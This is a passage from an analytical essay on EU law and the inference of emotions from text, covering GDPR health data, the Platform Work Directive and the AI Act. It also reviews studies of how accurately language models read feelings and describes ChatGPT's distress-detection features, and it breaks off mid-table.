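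That conclusion is right for most everyday emotions, but "never" is too strong given the case law of the Court of Justice. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name. The Court held that Article 9 covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, through comparison or deduction.

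The Court went further in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook's collection of data on people's visits to other websites. It held that Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court held that orders for non-prescription medicines on Amazon were health data, because a conclusion about the buyer needed only a certain degree of probability. Its adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, had thought that an order supports only a hypothetical conclusion about the buyer, since people buy such medicines for relatives or just in case.

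These rulings suggest that for mood scores, the content of the inference matters more than the technique. A note that a customer is annoyed about a form reveals nothing about her health. A label such as "probable depression" is clearly health data, since the GDPR's definition includes mental health, and a score that a company uses to find people at risk of suicide very probably is too. The insurance clerk whose line of dialogue triggers such a score would be protected even though she is well, because under *Meta* the inference need not be correct.

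The difficult cases are in between. One low-mood score after a bad day reveals little. But from six weeks of low scores, always at three in the morning, someone could infer insomnia or depression at least as confidently as they could infer an allergy from a packet of antihistamines. A company could therefore start with ordinary personal data and end up with health data just by keeping the scores. Calling them "engagement" or "wellness" scores would not change this, because the company's aim is irrelevant to whether they are health data.

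One objection is that this interpretation has no obvious limit. People often mention their illnesses to chat assistants, and in *Meta* the Court held that Article 9 covers a whole set of data if a company collects sensitive and other data together without separating them. Under a literal reading, the operator of a chat assistant would need an exception for almost any long conversation, even if it never inferred a mood. The Court has so far accepted such breadth because it wants a high level of protection for sensitive data.

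Because the GDPR defines health data broadly, it can restrict protective uses more than commercial ones. A bank that scores its customers' irritation for commercial reasons needs only an ordinary legal basis, while a service that looks for suicidal users to help them probably processes health data and also needs an exception to the ban on processing it. Explicit consent is one exception, but people in a crisis may never have given it. The exception for someone's vital interests applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and someone typing coherent messages usually isn't. The remaining exceptions mostly require a basis in national or EU law, or the involvement of health professionals.

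The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR, part of the Digital Omnibus package, would change little here. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that *directly* reveal sensitive facts, which would have removed many inferred conditions from its protection, but the Commission dropped that limit from the published proposal. The proposal does include a new exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite the developer's efforts to keep them out, but a company that sets out to score distress could hardly rely on it.

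### The Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). For many of them, the app assigns jobs, sets pay and can end the working relationship. The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (European Union, 2024), limits what these systems may do with personal data.

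Article 7(1)(a) bars platforms from processing any data about the "emotional or psychological state" of the people who work through them, including an existing mood label from any source. Article 7(1)(e) also bars them from processing any personal data to infer such a state, or to infer health, religion, trade union membership and several other characteristics. A courier's typed messages are personal data, so the platform may not run them through a program that scores his mood.

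The Directive contains a source-neutral rule, one that depends on the inference or its use, whether the inference came from text, face, voice or brain signals. This was evidently deliberate, because another item in the same list, Article 7(1)(f), covers biometric data and refers to the GDPR's definition. The EU adopted the Directive in October 2024, four months after the AI Act.

The rule is stricter than the AI Act's ban in other ways. Article 7 has no exception for medical or safety purposes, or for consent. It protects self-employed people as well as employees, and it applies from the start of recruitment. It covers automated monitoring, automated decisions, and any automated system that supports decisions affecting these workers "in any manner". It does not cover a human dispatcher who reads an angry message and remembers it.

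Article 7 has no safety exception, which could make it harder for platforms to help workers in distress. Suppose that a courier types "I can't cope with this any more" into the platform's support chat. If the assistant only replies with sympathy, it is probably neither monitoring his work nor supporting a decision about him, so Article 7 does not apply. If the platform's software flags the message as distress and passes it to a human who can arrange help, it processes data about his psychological state to support a decision that affects him, which Article 7, read literally, prohibits. A court might avoid this result, but a cautious platform might decide not to detect distress at all.

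Most couriers cannot yet rely on the rule in practice. A directive requires member states to pass national laws, and an individual generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. Only four of the 27 states met the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the only states with the necessary laws, and about half of the others were still debating theirs. The fourth is probably Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with those three among the subjects of *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Hungary, where the Budapest Bank decision was made, is not among the four.

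Some of the other countries are close to passing their laws. The Czech Republic has a draft act whose main provisions should take effect on 1 January 2027 (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*). Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to Eurofound (2026), the EU's agency for research on working conditions. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*). States that don't may face fines. Until a country passes its law, a courier there whose platform scores his messages has roughly the same protection as an office worker, under the GDPR and national employment law.

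### A courier and an office employee

Aware, an American company, sells software that analyses the messages employees write in Slack, Microsoft Teams and similar programs. CNBC reported in February 2024 that Aware's customers included Walmart, Delta and Starbucks, and the European companies Nestlé and AstraZeneca. Its analytics product tracks the mood of groups, such as how employees of a certain age or in a certain region react to a new company policy. Aware told CNBC that this product cannot name individuals, although a separate product for investigations can.

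A delivery platform in Italy that used such a program on its couriers' messages would very probably break the law that implements Article 7. Messages between couriers would raise a further problem, because Article 7(1)(b) protects private conversations. An Italian insurance company could use the same program on its claims staff without breaching the AI Act's ban, as the Commission interprets it, but it would still have to comply with the GDPR. Reporting only group results wouldn't remove that obligation, because the software processes each person's messages before it calculates an average. Group reporting would reduce the risk to individuals, though perhaps not by much in a team of four.

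Consent would rarely help the insurer, because employees usually cannot refuse their employer freely. The insurer would have to rely on legitimate interests and pass a separate balancing test for its employees, like the one NAIH demanded for the bank's staff. European human rights law also limits such monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), a company had dismissed an engineer after reading his private messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not established whether he knew of the monitoring in advance.

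The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Under point 4 of Annex III, these include systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, and systems for decisions on promotion, dismissal or the allocation of tasks based on personal traits. This covers a sentiment score for each employee that managers see before the annual appraisal, but probably not a chart of how a whole region feels about a new pension plan.

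From December 2027, the provider of such a scoring system will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and make sure it is appropriately accurate. The insurer will have to tell its employees and their representatives before it starts using the system. It must also put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and follow the provider's instructions for using the system. If the insurer makes a significant decision against an employee based on the score, she can demand an explanation of the system's role in it. These duties would help her find out about the score and perhaps correct it, but they would not stop the insurer from scoring her.

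The courier would have similar safeguards for the automated systems that his platform may lawfully use, and some of them are stronger. Under the Platform Work Directive, the platform must ask for workers' views when it writes its impact assessment, and must evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years. Only a human may suspend or close his account. The platform may not produce mood scores at all, so he does not need to depend on safeguards for those.

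### The imbalance of power and written text

The EU could partly justify protecting the courier more than the clerk by pointing to a difference in power. Software manages the courier directly, and he often has no human supervisor to ask about a score. He may be self-employed, with no protection against dismissal. The clerk has an employment contract and, in some countries, a works council. In Germany, for example, the works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that monitors staff. On this view, the Directive addresses an extreme imbalance, and the AI Act could reasonably leave milder ones to ordinary law.

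One weakness of this argument is that the AI Act already bans the same inference from the clerk's voice because of her vulnerable position. The insurer can deny her a promotion because of a score from either voice or text, and she is equally unlikely to find out. She could also hardly do her job without writing messages. In one respect text exposes her more than voice does, because companies usually keep written messages for years and can analyse them later.

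An employee can protect herself by controlling her wording only if she knows that software scores her messages. But Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga warn that people who feel watched and classified may limit what they express. If she removes all irritation from her messages, she may also stop reporting that the new claims system doesn't work.

Employers also have better reasons to analyse messages than faces. They may have to investigate harassment, keep records for regulators or find out why customers are leaving. A ban on every program capable of detecting anger in a message would hinder this work and affect ordinary chat assistants too. The Directive's wording partly avoids this problem because it targets systems that monitor workers or support decisions about them. A similar rule for all employers would still allow a chat assistant to reply gently to an upset worker, but would prohibit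 scoring the worker's emotions for an appraisal. It would need an exception for emergencies, which Article 7 of the Directive lacks.

The imbalance of power is therefore about as strong a reason to restrict explicit inference from employees' messages as to restrict inference from their voices. It is a weaker reason to ban all affect inference from text at work, because an inference that never reaches the employer adds little to the employer's power. A similar imbalance exists between banks and their customers. A customer who has fallen behind on her loan depends on the bank's goodwill, perhaps more than a clerk with a permanent contract depends on her manager's, and the AI Act's ban would not protect her even if the bank inferred her emotions from her voice on the phone.

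## Experiments on how well language models read feelings from text

Recital 44 cites the weak scientific basis of emotion recognition as one reason for banning it at work and in schools, but the research that the European Commission cites for this is about faces, not text. Language models predict fairly well which emotions readers will see in a message. They are much worse at predicting which emotions the writers themselves report, although few studies seem to have tested this.

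### What the research on faces implies for words

In its Guidelines on the ban, the European Commission supports its doubts about accuracy with an article from the American Civil Liberties Union, which relies on a review by five researchers. That review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), examined the common belief that each emotion has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger. It found that people make the expected face more often than chance would predict. But they often express anger in other ways, they also scowl for reasons unrelated to anger, and the pattern varies across cultures and situations, so nobody can safely infer anger from a scowl alone. Recital 44 lists the same three weaknesses as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability.

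Some researchers are more optimistic about reading feelings from faces. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes an experiment in which people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 evocative videos. Facial reactions to a video, averaged over many viewers, were a good predictor of the feelings it caused. Individuals varied a lot, however, and an employer who wants to know how one employee feels cannot average over many people.

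The review by Barrett and colleagues does not cover written text, so it cannot show that inference from text is unreliable. One experiment it describes suggests why words might be a better guide to feelings than faces, and why they might not. Psychologists promised preschool children a gift and then gave them something disappointing, such as a broken pair of cheap sunglasses. The children misleadingly smiled and thanked the adult, but their negative remarks about the gift showed what they felt. Adults writing to their bank or their boss also mix politeness with complaint, and a program has to identify which words reflect their feelings.

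One clear advantage of text over facial expressions is that a writer can name both an emotion and its cause, as in "I'm furious about the pension changes". But people also write ironically, quote others and leave their feelings out.

Barrett and colleagues also criticise researchers for writing "accuracy" when they have only measured agreement between observers. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, similarly distinguish how well observers judge what a person feels from how they respond to the facial expression they see. Studies of text need the same care because they use three different standards for a correct answer. Some compare a program's answers with other readers' judgments of what the writer felt, some with the answer key of a psychological test, and a few with the writer's own report.

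### Agreement with outside readers

Most competitions in language processing use the judgement of outside readers. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes one with more than 700 participants. Fluent speakers labelled over 100,000 short texts in more than 30 languages for joy, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust, and the competing programs had to predict the labels. The organisers state that the labels refer to perceived emotions, "the emotion most people believe the speaker might have felt".

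They scored the programs with a measure called F1. For each emotion,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the program's labels that match the readers' labels, and recall is the share of the readers' labels that the program finds. The final score is the average over the emotions, and 1 is perfect. The two best English entries both scored 0.823. One of them came from a team called Pai, which combined several language models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that the organisers trained for comparison, scored 0.708.

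The "correct" label sometimes differed from the majority view, despite the organisers' definition. An emotion counted as present if at least two readers chose it and its average intensity, on a scale from 0 to 3, was above 0.5. Suppose two of five readers saw moderate fear in a sentence (2 on the scale) and the other three saw none. The average would be 0.8, so the organisers would record fear, and a program that agreed with the majority would lose points.

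People can disagree a lot about what a speaker feels. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) used recorded conversations in which several people had rated each turn for pleasantness, energy and the speaker's sense of control. Agreement between two raters of the same turn averaged 0.411, where 1 would be perfect, but was much higher for pleasantness alone (0.689). A program that copied one rater exactly would still often disagree with another.

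### Scores on emotional-intelligence tests

Language models do even better on tests that psychologists designed for people. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five published tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models answered 81% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies.

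Only two of the five tests measure the ability to identify what somebody feels. On these, the models scored 78% and 85% and people scored 60% and 67%, so the models led by 18 percentage points on both. The other three tests measure the ability to choose the best way to handle an emotional situation, such as a colleague who has just lost his job crying ten minutes before a meeting. The models led by 26 to 30 points on those. Much of their advantage therefore comes from choosing sensible responses, which is useful in an assistant but is not the same as detecting a feeling.

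The answers are also easier to mark than guesses about real people's feelings. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the model must choose whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answer, presumably relief, comes from a psychological theory about which situations cause which emotions. A real person in Alfonso's position might be sad, perhaps because the supervisor once saved his job, but Alfonso is fictional and has no feelings that could contradict the answer key.

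Another test describes its characters in far more detail than most chat messages do, including physical signs that few people mention to a chat assistant. One character, Rachel, is at a concert by her favourite band. She feels like singing and dancing, her heart beats faster, and she wishes the moment could last forever.

The models may have seen some of the questions during training, since the questions from three of the tests are listed online. That probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the models scored 86% on a test whose questions are under copyright, which Schlegel and colleagues could print only in summary. The scores are good evidence that models know a lot about emotions in general.

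### The writer's own account

A program can score well against outside readers by making the same mistakes they do. Suppose the insurance clerk who wrote "Fine, I'll do it again" was amused, because the report had become a running joke with her manager. If five strangers label the message as anger, a program that also labels it as anger gets a perfect score, even though they are all wrong. The error goes unnoticed because only the clerk could correct it, and she wasn't asked.

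For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 American social media users to upload posts they had written in the previous year and choose, from 28 labels, all the emotions each post expressed. Other people and five language models then labelled the same 729 posts. The models' F1 score was 0.40. Human readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored 0.32, and those who differed in at least two of these scored 0.28. The models' precision averaged 0.38 across the emotions, so roughly six in ten of their labels did not match the writer's.

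Some of the errors were due more to the posts or their labels than to the models. One writer introduced a pet dove called Toki in two short sentences and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Other writers chose "neutral" for posts that contained obviously emotional language. Both people and models did best when the writer named the feeling, for example with the word "happy".

The score of 0.40 is not directly comparable with the 0.823 from the English competition, because choosing among 28 labels is harder than choosing among six, and more than half of the posts included images. The writers were also labelling what their posts expressed, which may differ from what they felt when they wrote them. Still, the results give little support to the idea that a program that matches readers' labels will also match writers' labels.

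The SemEval competitions have begun to use writers' own ratings of their feelings. A 2026 task used essays that American service workers wrote over several years, each with the writer's rating of how pleasant and how energetic they felt. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) presents the system that came first overall. Among 25 teams, it ranked first at estimating energy but sixth at estimating pleasantness, so a system that is good at one is not necessarily as good at the other. These rankings do not show how closely a system's estimates matched the writers' ratings.

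In a conversation, unlike in an essay, the other side influences what the user feels and says, and the user may hold back. Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) tested emotion inference in live conversations with 20 people aged 22 to 90 (*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*). Each person talked with a small humanoid robot twice, for about five minutes each time. GPT-4 wrote the robot's lines, with instructions to evoke a particular emotion, and inferred the user's emotion from a transcript. A separate program analysed the user's face. After each conversation, the users reported what they had felt.

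GPT-4's answer matched the user's report in 45% of cases. The face program's matched in 23.8%, excluding emotions it had no label for, compared with 16.7% expected from random guessing. It mostly reported disgust and anger, apparently because people look serious when they concentrate on talking to a machine. If an employer held the same conversations with its staff, the Commission's interpretation of the ban would cover the face program, which was the less accurate method in this experiment, but presumably not the analysis of the transcript.

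The 45% is less impressive than it looks. In the second round, the robot tried to make everyone happy and often succeeded, so users reported happiness in 14 of the 40 conversations. A program that always answered "happiness" would have been right 35% of the time. GPT-4 recognised happiness in 12 of the 14 cases, but it missed calm in seven of nine and attention in seven of eight. People seldom announce that they are calm. (GPT-4 was also asked for the user's "most notable emotion", and attention is an unlikely answer to that.)

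GPT-4 also confused what people were talking about with how they felt. When users told a story about having been scared, it tended to report a negative emotion, even if they now found the episode funny. A chat assistant that made the same mistake could misread a cheerful message about surviving a terrible job as a sign of current distress.

Few studies appear to compare models' inferences with people's own reports of their feelings in live conversation. Dragut and colleagues write that most studies rely on recorded data, simulations or passive observation. Their study is small, uses speech instead of typing and tests a model now several generations old. An experiment in which people typed to a current assistant about their own problems and then reported their feelings would give much better evidence about products such as ChatGPT.

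Some related evidence concerns personality, which is more stable than emotion. Horiuchi cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's personality traits from their old Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own reports, so they accounted for only about 8% of the variation in those reports.

### Differences between languages and groups

Recital 44 also gives discrimination as a reason for the ban, and unequal error rates can cause it. For text, the clearest evidence concerns language. The best scores in the competition that Muhammad and colleagues describe varied enormously:

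| Language | Best F1 score | Training texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.926 | 2,556 |
| English | 0.823 | 2,768 |
| Romanian | 0.794 | 1,241 |
| German | 0.740 | 2,603 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 0.683 | 2,226 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.674 | 3,728 |
| Swedish | 0.626 | 1,187 |
| Portuguese (Mozambique) | 0.548 | 1,546 |
| Yoruba | 0.461 | 2,992 |
| Swahili | 0.386 | 3,307 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.325 | 1,551 |

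The organisers supplied more training texts for Swahili than for English, so a shortage of labelled examples does not explain the gap. Language models have probably seen much less Swahili than English in their general training, which is harder to fix. The texts also differed. Annotators wrote the Hindi sentences specifically to express emotions, which must have made the emotions easier to spot, whereas the Yoruba and Emakhuwa material included news headlines. The differences in the table therefore reflect the kind of text as well as the language.

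Programs did worse on Mozambican than on Brazilian Portuguese, and worse on Nigerian Pidgin than on English. But the messages also differed between varieties, so dialect may not explain the gaps. A fairer test would have people describe the same events in different dialects and report how the events made them feel.

The differences matter within the EU too. If an insurer with offices in Bucharest and Stockholm scored its employees' emails with a single program that did as well as the best entries in the competition, the program would make more errors about the Swedish staff than about the Romanian staff. A Mozambican employee who writes Portuguese in the Lisbon office might also get worse scores than her Brazilian colleague, for reasons unrelated to how either of them feels.

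There is less evidence on gender and race. In the study by Li and colleagues, human readers read emotions slightly better when the author resembled them, which suggests that different groups express emotions somewhat differently. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race barely improved their answers. The study had too few authors in each group to show which groups' emotions the models misread most.

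Models may also pick up human prejudices. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models personas with different demographic traits and found that the models' biases in recognising emotions mirrored those of people. Ifländer and colleagues cite further studies in which the emotions of entire groups were misattributed. They call such patterns an emotional injustice, which can add to the self-censorship that monitoring already encourages. For example, a woman who knows that the office software tends to label her objections as anger might stop raising them.

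The discrimination argument therefore applies to text at least in principle, and for some languages the measured gaps are large. The argument might even be stronger for text than Recital 44 suggests it is for faces, because a face program does not fail just because of the language someone speaks. But developers can measure these gaps and reduce them with better data. A rule could require them to do so, or forbid using a system in languages where it performs badly, without banning it everywhere.

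### Whether an assistant could avoid inferring feelings

Emotion inference from text may be unreliable and sometimes unfair, but building assistants that don't do it looks very difficult. In experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues and by Zhang and Zhong, the models represented users' emotions without being asked to. Neither experiment compared these representations with what real users said they felt, so they show very little about whether the models' estimates are right.

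Language models seem to get better at reading feelings as their general language skill improves. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* found that larger models group specific emotions under broader ones in more complex hierarchies, which match human psychology more closely. A company therefore can't easily buy a model that is very good at language but can't infer emotions.

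Few users would want an assistant that couldn't recognise feelings in text. To make an angry letter to a landlord more polite, an assistant has to recognise which sentences are angry. It also has to recognise feelings to translate a love letter or explain why a friend's reply sounds cold. An assistant that recognised feelings in other people's messages but not in the user's own would need to know whose feelings each sentence expressed, which requires understanding those feelings.

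Engineers could try to remove emotional content from a message before the model reads it. Deleting words such as "sad" would not be enough, since even crude word averages can sort stories by emotion when the writer never names it. Rewriting each message in neutral language would remove more, but it would require a second model, which would have to detect the emotion first.

They could also train the assistant never to comment on feelings. This would change what the user sees, but perhaps little else, because a model can detect anger without expressing any in its reply.

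A more drastic method is to suppress the model's internal representations of emotion. But these also influence how the model behaves, so removing them would probably affect more than its judgements about users. For instance, an assistant without anything like Claude's "afraid" representation might respond worse when a user reports an overdose. This would need to be tested, and engineers might find a way to remove the ability to infer users' emotions without making such responses worse.

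Limiting explicit inference is much easier. An operator can avoid asking the model for emotion labels, keep feelings out of the memory feature and refuse requests such as "which of my employees sounds resentful?" Outsiders can check at least some of this by testing the product and inspecting its stored data. Verifying that a model forms no internal estimate of a user's feelings would be much harder.

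### How much of the reliability objection applies to text

Some of the errors in these studies come from weak models and should become rarer. GPT-4, for example, mistook a story about an old fear for present fear because it misunderstood the user, and newer models are much better at following a story. Wu, Zhang and colleagues report in *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) that methods based on general language models already compete with specialised ones. For text, the lack of specificity that Recital 44 cites is therefore partly a temporary problem. The gaps between languages may also narrow, though probably more slowly for languages with little written material.

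Other errors arise because the message doesn't show what the writer feels. Li and colleagues give the example "I got a cup of coffee", which can express different emotions depending on the speaker and the context. Even a better model would need more information about the writer, such as earlier conversations, to identify the emotion.

The experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that a record of someone's past moods can help a lot in predicting their next one if the record is accurate. The researchers tried to predict how human raters would judge a speaker's next turn. Repeating the raters' judgement of the same speaker's previous turn gave an agreement of 0.625, but this fell to 0.071 when a poor program's estimate replaced that judgement. The best model that had to predict from words and sound alone reached 0.140. These were fairly small models that the researchers trained themselves,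 so a leading language model might do better.

The operator of a chat assistant with a memory feature can make its inferences about emotions more reliable by storing more about the user, but this also makes them more intrusive, which is the other concern in Recital 44. For example, if a lawyer objected that an employer's mood scores were unreliable, the employer could respond by collecting two more years of emails.

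Operators could also act only on inferences in which the model is confident, but this works only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. Wen and colleagues compared two language models and found that one model's confidence helped to separate good predictions from bad ones, while the other's was useless. Operators therefore need to test a threshold such as 0.8 on a distress score for each model, preferably against what users say about themselves.

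Even a very good model's conclusions about feelings would be hard to prove. If a program reports that an employee resents her manager and she denies it, no further measurement can settle the matter, whereas if a fingerprint scanner confuses two employees, someone can take their fingerprints again. Her own account is the best evidence available, but she might be mistaken about her feelings or have good reason to hide them, so an employer who trusts the score more than her can always explain her denial away. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify from outside whether an author's label matches what the author felt.

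Defenders of text analysis can fairly point out that human readers agreed with the writers less than the models did in the study by Li and colleagues, and that no law stops a manager from guessing how employees feel from their emails. But a manager can read only so many emails, and can ask an employee who seems unhappy. A program can score every message from every employee, and if it misreads a certain way of writing, the error will affect everyone who writes that way.

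The weak science supports some restriction on inferring emotion from text, but less firmly than it does for faces. In the one live comparison, words were a better guide than facial movements, but inferences from words were still wrong more often than right. That is a poor basis for a decision about anyone's job, and it hardly justifies banning one method while leaving the other outside the ban. If future models agreed with users' own reports nine times out of ten, in every language an employer's staff use, the reliability objection would be much weaker, and the main concern would be the harm that accurate inference could cause.

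## ChatGPT's detection of distress

ChatGPT is probably the best-documented case of an everyday product inferring emotion from text. OpenAI, its developer, first labelled the emotional content of millions of conversations for a research study, without acting on the labels. Since September 2025, it has also acted on signs of distress, for example by switching the user to a different model or alerting a parent.

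### How OpenAI and MIT labelled conversations

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study OpenAI carried out with the MIT Media Lab, describes 25 classifiers. Each is a question about a conversation, which a language model answers with yes, no or unsure.

Five of the classifiers are broad and look for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence on the chatbot. If a broad classifier returned yes, the model ran the narrower ones linked to it. Twelve of these cover the user's messages, such as whether the user is seeking comfort or is upset when ChatGPT is unavailable. Six cover the assistant's messages, such as whether it calls the user "honey", and two cover an exchange between them. Only some of the 25 classifiers therefore estimate what a user feels. The model was also instructed to ignore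 any story that the user wanted help writing, which should prevent it from reading a character's dialogue as the user's own feelings, if it can tell that the dialogue is fiction.

OpenAI checked each classifier against a small set of its own example conversations, and the paper gives no error rates. Users' own answers provide better evidence. Among about 400 users who answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. In the accompanying trial, people who described themselves as lonelier at the start mostly did too. These differences between groups don't show that the label on any one conversation is right. Phang and colleagues present the classifiers as a source of descriptive statistics rather than a precise account of individual conversations.

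Long conversations caused a further problem in the trial, because a conversation counted as positive if any message in it triggered the classifier. Suppose a classifier wrongly answers yes for 1% of messages, independently of each other. It would then mislabel about 10% of conversations with ten messages and 63% of those with a hundred. The researchers tested a correction, which gives a conversation with *N* messages, *m* of them flagged, the score

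1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The score is the probability that *K* randomly chosen messages include at least one flagged message. If *K* is 10, one flagged message in a hundred gives a score of 0.1 instead of 1. With this correction the heaviest users scored lower, but still higher than the others.

The main analysis covered over 3 million conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The classifiers read English transcripts rather than audio, so they would presumably fall outside the AI Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users rarely or never triggered most classifiers, but a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. In a separate comparison of 398,707 conversations, spoken conversations triggered most classifiers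 three to ten times as often as typed ones did.

No employee read the conversations in the main analysis, but OpenAI attached the labels to internal user identifiers so that it could follow people over time. If any of these users were in the EU, the labels were personal data under the GDPR for the same reason that a bank's mood scores are.

### What the randomised trial found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial that 981 of 2,539 recruits completed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to typed chat, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

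On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial but also socialised less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain both changes, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. After adjusting for time spent using ChatGPT, both voice groups were less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than the text group. The differences were small (a coefficient of −0.11 for dependence with the engaging voice, on a scale from 1 to 5), and they faded with heavy use.

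People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial. This result most supports worries about heavy use, but the researchers did not randomise how long people spent chatting, and people who were already isolated may have chosen to chat longer. The correlation between time spent chatting and the change in socialising was −0.217, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The trial also did not test whether detecting feelings helps or harms users, because every group talked to a model that could infer their feelings.

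OpenAI was slow to act on the findings about heavy users. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, safety researchers suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small, and the idea stalled for months. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* adds that the company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

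### What ChatGPT does when it detects distress

The mildest way ChatGPT responds to signs of distress is by changing its reply. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that OpenAI trains its models to refer suicidal users to crisis lines and to avoid confirming delusions. In one of its examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT tells him that no aircraft can do that, suggests a calming exercise and asks whether he could talk to a doctor or a friend. If a user prefers ChatGPT to real people, it is supposed to encourage human contact.

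More than 170 clinicians helped with this work. They found that the new GPT-5 model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o in difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time about whether an answer was desirable, so even if the assistant detected distress perfectly, experts would sometimes disagree about how it should respond.

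ChatGPT may also pass the conversation to another model. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. These models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI considers them more consistent in following safety guidelines. The user gets a different reply, and OpenAI doesn't have to notify anyone else.

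*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, a form of memory that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2026. These are short notes about earlier warning signs, so that ChatGPT can answer a harmless-looking question more carefully because of what the user wrote days earlier. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its internal tests across several conversations, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an inaccurate note could influence replies in later conversations.

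Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when ChatGPT detects acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar feature for adults, who can nominate a friend or relative in advance. If the monitoring software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then examine the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, without any quotations from the chat.

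The Decoder reports that OpenAI's human reviewers examine conversations in which users express an intent to harm others, and can contact the police if there is an immediate risk of serious physical harm. For self-harm, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* instead describes showing local crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, directing the user to emergency help.

These measures do not always work. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the American organisation Common Sense Media tested the version for teenagers and found that the promised protections were not working as described. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reports failures of the parental alerts.

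Adults may never discover the contact feature. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a journalist watched a colleague open a new account, and ChatGPT did not mention the feature. When the colleague asked about it aloud, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature did not yet work in voice mode, where the 2025 study had found far more emotional conversations than in typed chat.

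### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how common these signs are. The last column below applies OpenAI's percentages to the more than one billion weekly users reported in its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), assuming the rates have not changed.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, out of one billion |
|---|---|---|---|
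| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
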